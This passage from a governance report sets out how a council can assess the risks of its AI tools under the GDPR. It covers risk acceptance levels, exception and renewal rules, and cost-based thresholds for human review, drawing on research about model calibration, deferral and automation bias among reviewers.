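The controller sends the authority its DPIA, the purposes and methods of the processing, and the planned safeguards. If the authority believes the processing would infringe the GDPR, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and it can take another six if the case is complex. It may pause these periods while it waits for information. It can also use its other powers, including the power to ban the processing. A controller should not treat silence as approval, because the authority may intervene later.

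The duty to consult depends on the controller's own rating, which gives a project team a reason to call a high residual risk "medium". One-way automation helps here too. Software can raise a residual risk to "high" on its own, but lowering it from "high" should require written reasons from a named person outside the project.

Very severe harms need a separate rule, because the EDPB considers that they can make even an unlikely risk unacceptable, and a score that multiplies likelihood by severity can hide them. For example, an applicant hiding from a violent former partner could be killed if her address leaked. On four-level scales, this risk might score only 4, the same as an occasional one-week delay in answering applicants.

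The likelihood rating is also least reliable for rare events, because hardly anyone has data on them. A rating of 1 may mean only that nobody at the council has heard of such a case. The software should therefore check severity before the score and send every risk with the highest severity to the chief executive.

### Approval levels

The EDPB expects controllers to explain their risk acceptance levels as part of their method. The council's DPIAs score risks from 1 to 16, and the council could define four levels for these scores. A severity of 3 makes a risk at least moderate, and a severity of 4 makes it at least substantial, however low its score.

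| Residual risk | Example | Who may accept it | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (score 1 to 3) | A translated leaflet contains a clumsy sentence | The chief executive, in advance, through a general rule | The chief executive reviews the rule every year |
| Moderate (4 to 6) | Applicants occasionally wait an extra week for an answer | The head of the department that will use the system | Someone outside the project has commented on the assessment |
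| Substantial (8 to 9) | The address of an applicant in hiding leaks, which scores 4 but has the highest severity | The chief executive | The chief executive gives written reasons and answers any objection from the DPO |
| High (12 to 16) | The tool often ranks people with career breaks too low | Nobody at the council alone | The chief executive has the team reduce the risk, abandons the project or consults the authority |

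The DPO advises at every level but accepts no risk. The chief executive still approves each DPIA as a whole, so the levels mainly determine who has to consider each risk before the chief executive does.

A project's risk level should match its worst risk, because averaging a serious risk with eleven harmless ones would hide it. But several moderate risks can add up, especially if they affect the same people. For example, an applicant with a disability might face a form that is hard to use, a misread CV and a slow complaints process. The council could raise a project's level by one if more than three moderate risks affect the same group.

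Banks may come across something similar. The OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework that combines illustrative risk tiers with controls for human involvement (OCC, 2026). The document uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.

### What an exception record contains

Accepting a risk means going ahead with the risk that remains once all the required safeguards are in place, while granting an exception means going ahead without one of those safeguards. An exception can apply only to the organisation's own rules, since no manager can excuse the council from doing a DPIA or telling applicants about the ranking. If an internal rule also helps meet a legal duty, a lawyer has to check that the exception would not breach that duty.

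Some internal rules should not allow exceptions either. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) describes a new provision that lets the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. The provision has alarmed experts. A ban that one official can lift for a single project is more like a default. An organisation that wants to allow a banned use should change the ban openly, with the approval of whoever adopted it.

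The council's own rules forbid using any version of a ranking tool before its bias test is finished. The vendor will not finish testing version 4 until 30 April 2027. Human resources requests an exception to launch the tool on 1 March because three vacancies that usually attract about 300 applicants each will open that month.

| Entry | What the record needs | What human resources writes |
|---|---|---|
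| Scope | The rule, the system version, and the people and uses concerned | "Recruitment" |
| Reason | Why the organisation cannot follow the rule yet, and what waiting would cost | "Efficiency" |
| Substitute safeguards | Measures that protect people in the meantime and already work | "Recruiters will pay close attention" |
| Owner | The person who has to make sure that the project meets the rule | "Human resources" |
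| Approver | A person with authority over the rule and no stake in the project | The head of human resources |
| Expiry | A fixed date, and what happens to the system on that date | "When the test is finished" |

Software can return this request without involving a reviewer, because it can detect that the owner is a department, that the approver runs the project and that the expiry has no date. The missing date matters most, because the exception would never end if the vendor cancelled the test. A person has to judge whether the reason is good enough and whether the substitute safeguards would work.

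The software can also enforce the expiry date by blocking access to the tool. This is a safe default for a ranking tool, since recruiters can read applications without it, but blocking a system that schedules home care visits would be dangerous. For such a system, the approver should decide in advance how the council would replace it or who would make an urgent decision.

### How renewals turn exceptions into policy

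An exception is easier to renew than to grant because, by the time it expires, employees rely on the system and no harm may have come to light. In recruitment, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the system is harmless, because rejected applicants usually cannot tell when it has ranked them wrongly.

Suppose the council grants exceptions for three months at a time, the owners always ask to renew them, and the council agrees 90% of the time. The average exception then lasts 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 periods, or two and a half years. If the council agreed only half the time, the average would be two periods, or six months. Each approver decides on only three months, so possibly nobody ever considers whether the council should go without the safeguard for years.

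M-25-21 does not fully prevent this. Someone must review each waiver for the annual certification, but the memo does not limit how many times the chief AI officer can certify the same one. Publication at least lets outsiders notice when a waiver keeps being renewed.

The council could allow one renewal and require someone more senior than the original approver to grant it. If the chief executive granted the exception, the elected council could decide on the renewal. After that, whoever is responsible for the rule would have to either enforce it or change it for everyone. The software can count how many times each exception has been renewed and how many exceptions each rule has. If nine out of twelve projects have an exception to the same rule, the council has in practice chosen to do without that safeguard.

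Sometimes the rule is at fault. A rule that demands test results from 500 past applicants is impossible to meet for a job that attracts ten people a year. The council should replace it with one that small recruitments can meet, such as requiring a recruiter to read every application. Whoever approves the new rule accepts the remaining risk for all the projects it covers, and should first read the record of past exceptions.

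### The council's unfinished bias test

Human resources resubmits its request with a named owner, the chief executive as approver and an expiry date of 31 May. The draft DPIA rates the risk that the tool overlooks people with career breaks at 2 for likelihood and 3 for severity, which gives a moderate score of 6. But the likelihood rating is based on the test of version 3, which gave no separate rate for people with career breaks.

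The head of legal services raises the likelihood to 4 until the new results arrive. This may well exaggerate the risk, but the council has no evidence for a lower rating. The change raises the score to 12, which is high, so an exception to the internal rule would not be enough to allow a launch on 1 March. The council would also have to consult the data protection authority, which could take longer than the test. The authority would probably ask for the test results anyway.

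Human resources then suggests calling the launch a pilot. M-25-21 exempts pilots from its required practices if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer, but the GDPR has no such exemption. The pilot would still rank real applicants, and a wrong ranking could keep one of them from getting a job.

The only other way to launch in March is to adopt a substitute safeguard that would protect applicants even if the test went badly. Human resources proposes that recruiters read the 300 highest-ranked of the 900 applications, plus every lower-ranked one from someone with a career break. If 40% of the other 600 applicants have had a break, recruiters would read 540 applications, which would take 54 hours at six minutes each. Reading all 900 would take 90 hours.

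However, the tool would identify career breaks from dates it may have misread. The test could also reveal a problem affecting another group, such as people with foreign qualifications, who were the subject of two complaints to the other council. Reading all 900 applications would protect everyone, but the ranking would then save no time and the council would have no reason to launch early.

The chief executive refuses the exception and gives the project conditional approval. Recruiters will read all the applications for the three vacancies, which takes 60 hours more than reading only the 300 highest-ranked. Before anyone sees the test results, the chief executive also requires that the tool rank no more than 5% of suitable applicants too low in any group the vendor tests.

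The software can compare the vendor's figures with this limit. Human resources may launch the tool only after someone outside the project has confirmed that the test covered version 4 and people with career breaks, and the chief executive has accepted the updated residual risk. If the vendor is late, the tool stays off.

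## Calculating a review threshold and testing it

The hiring tool went to reviewers because it matched hard triggers. Most of the council's projects match none, so the council has to decide how likely an error must be to justify a review. A review is worth doing when p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the automated assessment contains a material error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the review. p is hard to estimate, and the council will underestimate L if it counts only its own costs.

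### When a review pays for itself

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the council pays c and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is cheaper if

c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

which simplifies to p × d × L > c, or p > c / (d × L). The right-hand side is the threshold for p.

Reviewing the assessment of the tool that drafts replies to residents' emails takes five hours at €80 an hour. The reviewer catches 60% of material errors, and an undetected error costs €40,000 on average. The table shows the threshold for this case and two variations.

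| Case | c | d | L | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool | €400 | 0.6 | €40,000 | 1.7% |
| The same tool with a poor reviewer | €400 | 0.2 | €40,000 | 5% |
| A system that could do severe harm | €400 | 0.6 | €2 million | 0.03% |

If the email tool's assessment has a 4% chance of a material error, the review avoids an expected loss of 0.04 × 0.6 × €40,000 = €960, more than its €400 cost. With the poor reviewer it avoids only €320, so under the rule the council would skip the review. The council should instead treat this result as a reason to improve the review. Raising d from 0.2 to 0.6 would avoid another €640 per case, so the council could spend up to that much per review on the improvement.

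A d of 0.6 is a plausible average, but individual reviewers may differ widely. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* estimated how well 30 reviewers recognised cases in which medical care had harmed a patient. The average reviewer caught 65% of them, the worst 6% and the best 93%. On average, reviewers also raised false alarms in 18% of the cases without such harm. At that rate, if a false alarm at the council costs €500 to resolve, false alarms add about €90 to the cost of a review and raise the email tool's threshold to 2.0%.

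Doctors have used this kind of reasoning for decades. *The threshold model revisited* explains Pauker and Kassirer's model, in which a doctor should treat a patient once the probability of disease passes the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes the two thresholds that apply when an imperfect test is available. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one. The test is useful only between them.

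There is also an upper threshold, above which it is better to discard an automated draft and write the assessment from scratch than to review the draft. If an official could write the email tool's assessment for €2,000 and would leave a material error in 5% of such assessments, the expected cost would be €2,000 + 0.05 × €40,000 = €4,000. Reviewing the draft has an expected cost of €400 + p × 0.4 × €40,000, which reaches €4,000 when p is 22.5%.

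### How many clean cases it takes

The council can leave the email tool and similar projects unreviewed only if p is below 1.7%. It can show that p is this low by checking a random set of automated assessments and finding no material errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance that all n checked cases are clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n. After n clean cases, the error rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

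The council therefore needs 180 cases with no errors found to show that the rate is below 1.7%, provided the checkers notice every error. If they catch only 60%, the limit becomes 3 / (0.6 × n), or 5/n, and the council needs 300 cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking, when a drug trial reports no side effects, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

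For the system that could do severe harm, testing the 0.03% threshold would take about 9,000 clean cases, or 15,000 if checkers catch 60% of errors. A council with 200 projects a year would need 45 years to reach even the lower number, so a hard trigger is the practical choice for such systems.

The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which describes its use in drug regulation. If only 40 of the council's 180 clean cases involved residents' data, the upper limit for that group is 3/40, or 7.5%. The real rate may be far lower.

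If the checkers find one error, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the council needs 285 cases instead of 180. It may not keep drawing new samples until one is clean, meaning that it contains no errors. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes lawyers doing this when they search large collections for relevant documents. They test a random sample of the unread documents, resume the search if it contains a relevant one, and test again later. When the true error rate is 1.7%, a sample of 180 has about a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance of at least one clean sample in five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. To allow for five attempts, the council can require 99% confidence each time, which takes about 280 clean cases per attempt.

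### Estimating the chance of an error

The council hardly needs to estimate p for a full DPIA. The best model in PIA-Bench missed more than half of the risks that US agencies had identified, so an unreviewed draft will very probably contain a material error. The cost rule is more useful for the short assessments of modest projects, where most outputs are correct.

Past error rates are the best starting point for setting the threshold. The council could have people check 350 past projects that matched no hard trigger, and group the results by triage score.

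| Triage score | Projects checked | Material errors found | Estimated error rate if checkers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 200 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 100 | 2 | 3.3% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4 | 13% |

With a threshold of 1.7%, the council should review projects that score four or more. That includes the email tool, which scores eight, but not the leaflet translator, which scores two. One error in 200 cases does not prove that the lowest group's error rate is below the threshold, because the council can only rule out rates above 4% with 95% confidence. But the cost rule only needs a best estimate, so it is reasonable to act on one where an error would do limited and reversible damage, as long as the council keeps checking. Where the losses would be larger, the council should keep reviewing projects until it has proof that the rate is below the threshold.

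These rates have to come from ordinary work. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes AI agents whose work another model screens, calculates the share of outputs that pass with an error by multiplying the error rate by the share of errors the screening misses. It warns against taking the error rate from tests with planted errors, since the testers decide how many to plant. If 3.3% of the middle group's assessments were wrong and reviewers caught 60% of those, about 1.3% of the group's assessments would still be wrong after review.

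A past rate is the same for every project in a group. The model's own confidence might help distinguish between projects if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, with each model stating the probability that its answer was right. Each model's score was the average squared difference between that probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among the four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, but five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newest Google models in the test.

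Even a well-calibrated model is hard to rely on at such low thresholds. It would have to be at least 98.3% sure to clear a project, and the council would have to know that the model is right 99% of the time, not 97%, when it reports 99% confidence. Verifying this would take hundreds of checked cases in which the model gave that answer. Stated confidence is therefore more useful for ranking cases than for clearing them.

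Disagreement between runs is also a sign that a project needs human review. If the software assesses the same project three times and rates it low-risk only twice, a person should look at it. Agreement is a much weaker sign that a rating is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per model to each question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science cases, and in 48% of those the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were unusually hard, so the council should not expect that error rate, but a model can still repeat a mistake as consistently as a correct answer.

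Newer reasoning models may not solve this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. Ding found some of the same confident errors in GPT and Claude models, so using models from different companies helps only partly. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) calls consistent errors a blind spot of evaluation without an answer key. Disagreement between answers can therefore be a reason to send a case to review, but agreement should not cancel another warning.

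### From Chow's rule to conformal risk control

Since at least 1970, researchers have studied when a program should leave a decision to someone else. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys this work and describes its classic result, Chow's rule. The rule assigns a penalty to an error and a smaller penalty to a rejection, which hands the case to a person. The program should answer only if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the penalty for an error, is less than the penalty for a rejection. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for a rejection is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, so the program answers only when it is more than 80% sure, and being 96% sure rather than 88% makes no difference.

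Chow's rule is the cost rule for a reviewer who catches every error. With c = €400 and L = €40,000, it requires 99% confidence to skip review, compared with 98.3% when the reviewer catches only 60% of errors. It also assumes the program's probabilities are exact. If they are only estimates, Hendrickx and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off based on the errors and false alarms the program produces on real cases.

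They also distinguish ambiguity, where a case could reasonably go either way, from novelty, where it is unlike anything in the training data. A confidence score may not reveal novelty. For example, software trained only on office programs may give its assessment of the council's first drone project a high confidence score without good reason. A separate check should therefore compare each project with earlier ones and send it to a person if nothing similar exists.

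Selective prediction compares cut-offs by the share of cases the program answers and the error rate among them. A stricter cut-off usually lowers both. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this on 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each model had to pick the legal holding the court was citing, but in 1,670 passages none of the listed holdings was right. In those passages, six language models still picked a holding 38% to 86% of the time. Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of text, did so 30% of the time, but it also declined to answer 26% of the passages that did have a correct option.

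Demir then accepted an answer from one of the language models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, only if a decision model agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. On these figures, the change is an improvement if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review. When it was set at ten times as bad, the best policy for most pairs of models sent over half of the passages to a person. The corresponding ratio for the email tool is 100. Demir knows of no measured ratio for legal research and argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should choose how cautious the tool is. By the same argument, the council should choose how cautious its assessment software is.

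Learning to defer trains the hand-over rule on people's decisions as well as the model's, so d in the cost rule varies from case to case. A recruitment manager might catch most errors about recruiters' work but few about encryption, so the software would send the manager only cases about recruiters' work. Training the rule requires many cases that both people and the model have judged, which a single council is unlikely to have.

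*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) presents a method for using checked cases to choose a cut-off with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the council has checked 200 assessments and wants at most 2% of all projects to pass with a material error. It chooses the most permissive cut-off at which (errors passed + 1) / (200 + 1) is no more than 2%, which allows up to three errors. The share of projects that pass with a material error then stays within the target on average, across repeated samples of checked cases and new cases. According to the theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), this holds if the new case is exchangeable with the checked ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of projects.

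The guarantee covers all projects, including those that go to review. If 2% of all projects pass with an error but only a quarter of projects pass, 8% of the ones that pass are wrong. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) uses a variant that directly limits the error rate among passed cases, and calculates the minimum share of cases that must go to review. With an overall error rate μ and a target α, that share is (μ − α) / (1 − α). If 8% of the council's automated assessments contain a material error and its target is 1.7%, at least 6.4% must go to a person, even if the software ranks every faulty assessment first for review.

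Kotte also tested whether a cut-off chosen on old data still worked on new datasets. When the overall error rate on the new dataset exceeded the target, the guarantee failed in 14 of 16 tests. The models were fairly small, but the failure follows from the method, because a guarantee based on last year's projects does not cover projects of a different kind. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports no such failures in its own tests, where a model judged texts and uncertain cases went through a second automated check before the system could abstain. A second check like this could reduce the number of cases that need human review.

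### Why the model should not decide when to ask

A seemingly simpler option is to tell the model to ask for help when it is unsure. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as which loan applications a lender approved. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person. To separate this choice from the model's beliefs about its own accuracy, the researchers told it how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases.

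GPT-5-mini handed over half of its cases when its accuracy was 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. If an error is four times as bad as asking a person, a model should hand over cases when its accuracy is below 75%, so GPT-5-mini handed over too few and GPT-5-nano too many. Neither size nor family predicted a model's behaviour. When models were not given the accuracy figure, their estimates of their own accuracy were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

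Telling GPT-5-mini the costs and letting it reason for longer raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%. A small Qwen model that the researchers trained to calculate the expected cost chose correctly almost every time with the accuracy figure and about 84% of the time without it. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but an ordinary program can do it without training, so the council should have its software estimate p and a separate program apply the threshold.

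A model that can refer problems to a person may not do so. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), coding agents could hand over problems they were unable to solve. Several models used this option and wasted less effort, but the Qwen3-Coder models largely did not use it. Encouraging models to hand over problems also risks making them give up on ones they could have solved.

### Whose losses count

An organisation that counts only its own losses in L will usually set the threshold too high. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, give an example from content moderation, where a model decides whether posts contain hate or violence. They valued a wrong decision by the business lost when customers leave because of undetected errors, which leaves out the harm to people who see a violent post or have a harmless one removed. They put the cost of a review at about 64% of the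 cost of a wrong decision. By the cost rule, even a perfect reviewer should then see only decisions that are more than 64% likely to be wrong, although the cut-off that worked best in their tests was near 50%.

That may be acceptable for a company's staffing plan, but a DPIA has to count harm to people too. Of the €40,000 for the email tool, €10,000 might be the council's own cost for complaints and repairs. The other €30,000 would be harm to residents, for example if messages about debt or illness from 100 people reach strangers and the council values each case at €300. If the council left out this harm, the threshold would rise from 1.7% to 6.7%, and a project with a 4% chance of error would pass without review.

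Such harm has no market price. Compensation in similar cases offers some guidance, but it omits people who never learn what happened to them. The council can avoid part of the problem by calculating how large the harm must be to justify a review. At p = 4% and d = 0.6, a review is worth its cost if L is more than €400 / (0.04 × 0.6), or about €16,700. Officials who disagree on whether to value the harm at €30,000 or €60,000 can still agree that it exceeds €16,700, and then they should order the review.

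Some people will object to putting any price on harm, because saving staff time does not make up for denying someone a home or a job. They have a point: the rule adds up everyone's losses without accounting for who bears them. The council should therefore use the rule only for harm that it can reverse or compensate, and rely on hard triggers for the rest. Even for those harms, the rule only shows where reviewers' time does the most good, not whether the residual risk is acceptable.

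### Random checks of cleared cases

When the software clears a project, nobody finds out whether it was right. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can cause a lasting error in a system that learns from its reviewers. If the model happens to get the first few cases of some kind right, the system may rate the model as reliable on all of them, stop sending them to people, and so never receive the evidence that would correct the rating. The paper's algorithm assumes the lowest accuracy consistent with the reviews so far, which sends more cases to people while there are few reviews.

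Random checks serve the same purpose and are simpler. Each quarter, the DPO could check ten of the roughly 40 projects that the software has cleared. A program should pick the ten after clearance, so that no team knows in advance whether its project will be checked. Ideally, the DPO would check each project before it starts, while an error can still be corrected without harm. If the DPO finds an error, the council should look for other projects that passed for the same reason.

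Checking ten cases a quarter is enough to notice a serious problem but proves little about the error rate. If the DPO finds no errors in a year's 40 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5% on the error rate, or 12.5% if the DPO catches only 60% of errors. Checking 180 cases would take four and a half years. Five councils that use the same software with the same settings could check 200 cases between them in one year, but the result would be an average, and a council with careless project teams could have a higher error rate.

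Counting individual statements instead of projects gives larger numbers, but these can be misleading. If ten statements rely on the same outdated contract, all ten are wrong, so 180 clean statements from six assessments are much weaker evidence than 180 clean assessments.

The council should base the sample size on the error rate it wants to show. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) recounts that lawyers searching document collections once settled on samples of 2,399 documents because a sample that size estimates the share of relevant documents left unread to within two percentage points. Lawyers then used the number out of habit, and it even became part of a formula for when to stop searching. A compliance team could easily fall into the same habit with a sample of ten a quarter.

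### When reviewers run out of time

If the cost rule selects more cases than people can review, the council should rank them by the expected loss avoided per euro of review, (p × d × L) / c.

| Project | p | d | L | c | Loss avoided | Per euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-room booking | 10% | 0.8 | €8,000 | €200 | €640 | 3.2 |
| Email replies | 5% | 0.6 | €40,000 | €400 | €1,200 | 3.0 |
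| Staff handbook chatbot | 8% | 0.7 | €3,000 | €100 | €168 | 1.7 |
| Parking forecasts | 3% | 0.3 | €60,000 | €400 | €540 | 1.4 |

All four reviews are worth doing, but if the council has only €600 of reviewers' time, it should review the booking system and the email tool, which would avoid an expected loss of €1,840. If it ranked the systems by chance of error alone, it would review the booking system and the chatbot first, which would avoid an expected loss of €808 and leave too little time for the email tool.

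Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to check only one answer in five. They ranked answers by the chance of error, its severity, and how clearly the available evidence showed the right correction. Compared with ranking by the chance of error alone, this found about as many wrong answers but left 72% of them uncorrected instead of 88%. It never selected claims that stretched a finding beyond the evidence, because these errors had no obvious correction.

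An assessment reviewer should not copy that part of the method. Applying the vendor's bias test on one group of applicants to a different group is this type of error. The reviewer can stop the project without knowing the right figure, so an error is worth finding even if nobody can yet correct it.

Some organisations raise the threshold when staff are busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mentions the restaurant booking service OpenTable, whose customer-service agents follow hand-over rules that the company can adjust when staff are short. Saketos and colleagues give a reason for doing so. Each case in the queue delays the ones behind it, so adding another does more harm as the backlog grows. However, their model has to answer or join the queue at once, whereas an assessment can wait while the project stays off, so the council should let cases wait by default. If it raises the threshold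 instead, it accepts more risk, and the person who approved the threshold has to approve the change.

Giving each reviewer more cases is not a solution if their work gets worse. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats human performance as varying with workload and sets upper and lower limits on how much work people receive. At the same error rate, 20 reviews with d = 0.6 catch as many errors as 60 reviews with d = 0.2. If tripling the workload reduced d by that much, the council would pay for 40 more reviews without catching more errors.

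### Events that reopen the threshold

A threshold is correct only for the values that went into it. Someone should recalculate it at least once a year, and whenever one of these events occurs:

| Event | Value that may change | What the council does |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, or the council changes its prompts | p | Repeats the test on past assessments and restarts the count of clean cases |
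| A law or its official interpretation changes | p and L | Updates the legal rules and rechecks cleared projects that relied on the old ones |
| An incident or a justified complaint | p, d or L | Finds out whether the software erred more than expected, a reviewer missed the error, or the harm was greater than assumed |
| New kinds of projects arrive | p and L | Reviews all of them until it has an error rate for that kind |
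| Reviewers leave or get more work | d and c | Measures again how many errors they catch |

A new model version can behave differently even if it is better on average, which is why the count restarts with each one. The two GPT-5 models asked for help at very different points despite belonging to the same family, and in ConfidenceBench a newer Google model was less calibrated than older ones. But if the vendor changes the model every three months and the DPO checks ten cases in that time, the count will never reach 180. The council should therefore ask for a contract that lets it stay on one version until it has tested the next. If the old version had a higher error rate, the council should keep using that rate until it has evidence for a lower one.

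Some changes in the law, such as the start of the FRIA duty, have a known date, so the council can schedule the recalculation.

A single incident does not prove that the threshold is wrong. With 160 cleared projects a year and an error rate of 1%, the council should expect one or two material errors a year, and the threshold of 1.7% allows for that. Five or more would happen by chance in about 2% of years, so that many would be strong evidence that the error rate is higher than the council assumed. However, one incident is enough to show that the threshold is wrong if it reveals that L was wrong. For example, if a leaked email lets a violent former partner find a resident, the council has learned that its email tool can do severe harm, and such projects then need a hard trigger instead of a calculation.

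## Making sure that review is more than a signature

The cost rule for thresholds depends on d, the chance that a reviewer catches a material error. In experiments, d ranges from about a quarter to more than nine in ten. Reviewers do best when they can find the right answer quickly, form their own view before seeing the software's assessment, and have the time and authority to change the result. A signature shows none of this, so an organisation also has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and keep a record of what they checked.

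### Experiments on people who check machine output

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), the combination beat both people alone and AI alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were in making decisions, while people who created content with AI tended to gain. Studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

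The same team repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (2026) with 1,955 results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Results varied too much between studies for these averages to predict how well an official will review a DPIA. The averages still suggest giving reviewers the questions that people can answer better than the software, such as whether recruiters really read low-ranked applications.

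A study of court cases is closer to compliance work. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, a US court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first check the creditor's documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026), 66 law students did these checks, with up to ten minutes per case to decide whether it met seven legal requirements. One group worked alone, while the other saw recommendations from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, with quotations from the case file. Average accuracy was about 88% without the assistant and 94% with it, and the assisted students needed 26% less time per requirement.

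The assisted students also caught 94% of the cases in which the creditor asked for more than its original complaint allowed, compared with 61% for the others. They caught most of the wrong recommendations but followed some. The conditions were favourable, since the students had 80 minutes of training and a fixed list of questions they could answer from the file.

Other reviewers have done much worse. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors who checked AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The same paper describes another experiment in which recruiters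 who had a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

Auditors may behave similarly. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tested generative AI for weaknesses, with and without AI agents. The agents helped them find more, but the auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. The drafts may have been good, so this does not prove that the auditors were careless.

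Review can also work well. *For the record*, an overview of AI-written medical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that a reviewer can compare a dictated note with the recording or their own memory. The reviewer of a DPIA has no recording to show how the council will use its hiring tool, but a recruitment manager knows much of this from experience.

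*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work than when paid online participants judged unfamiliar cases. Experts can still show this bias, as the radiologists did. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies use artificial tasks, so an organisation cannot assume its own reviewers will match a published catch rate.

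### The false references in Deloitte's report

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The 237-page report, dated 4 July 2025, cited academic works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors. He noticed the first one because the report credited a law professor at his university with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

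In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said that its team had used generative AI after finishing the substantive work, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. Everyone on the team had been trained, including on the importance of checking all outputs against source materials. The team reviewed the text and corrected some errors but missed others, and a second review after a newspaper's enquiry found more.

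Deloitte refunded A$97,587 of its A$440,000 fee, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The finance department told a Senate hearing it learned of the errors from the media. The employment department said the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. That may be true, but Rudge considered the invented quotation serious because the report was in effect an audit of the department's legal compliance.

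References are among the easiest claims to check. A program can look up each title in a library catalogue, and a person can then check whether the work supports the sentence. The timing was also a problem, because formatting seems harmless once the main work is done. The council's software should therefore lock the text after review. If anyone uses a language model on it again, even to tidy the footnotes, a person has to check every changed passage before approval.

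*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) identified over 1,000 US court filings with invented citations. In 2026, New York's courts adopted a model rule under which a signature certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed any AI-assisted filing. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) objects that courts prescribe training, checklists and review because they lack evidence on how often legal AI fails and how likely people are to notice its errors.

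### Green's critique of human oversight

Green (2022) objected more broadly to policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are "unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). He argued that such policies legitimise the use of faulty algorithms without fixing them, and that institutions rather than individual overseers should be the main safeguard.

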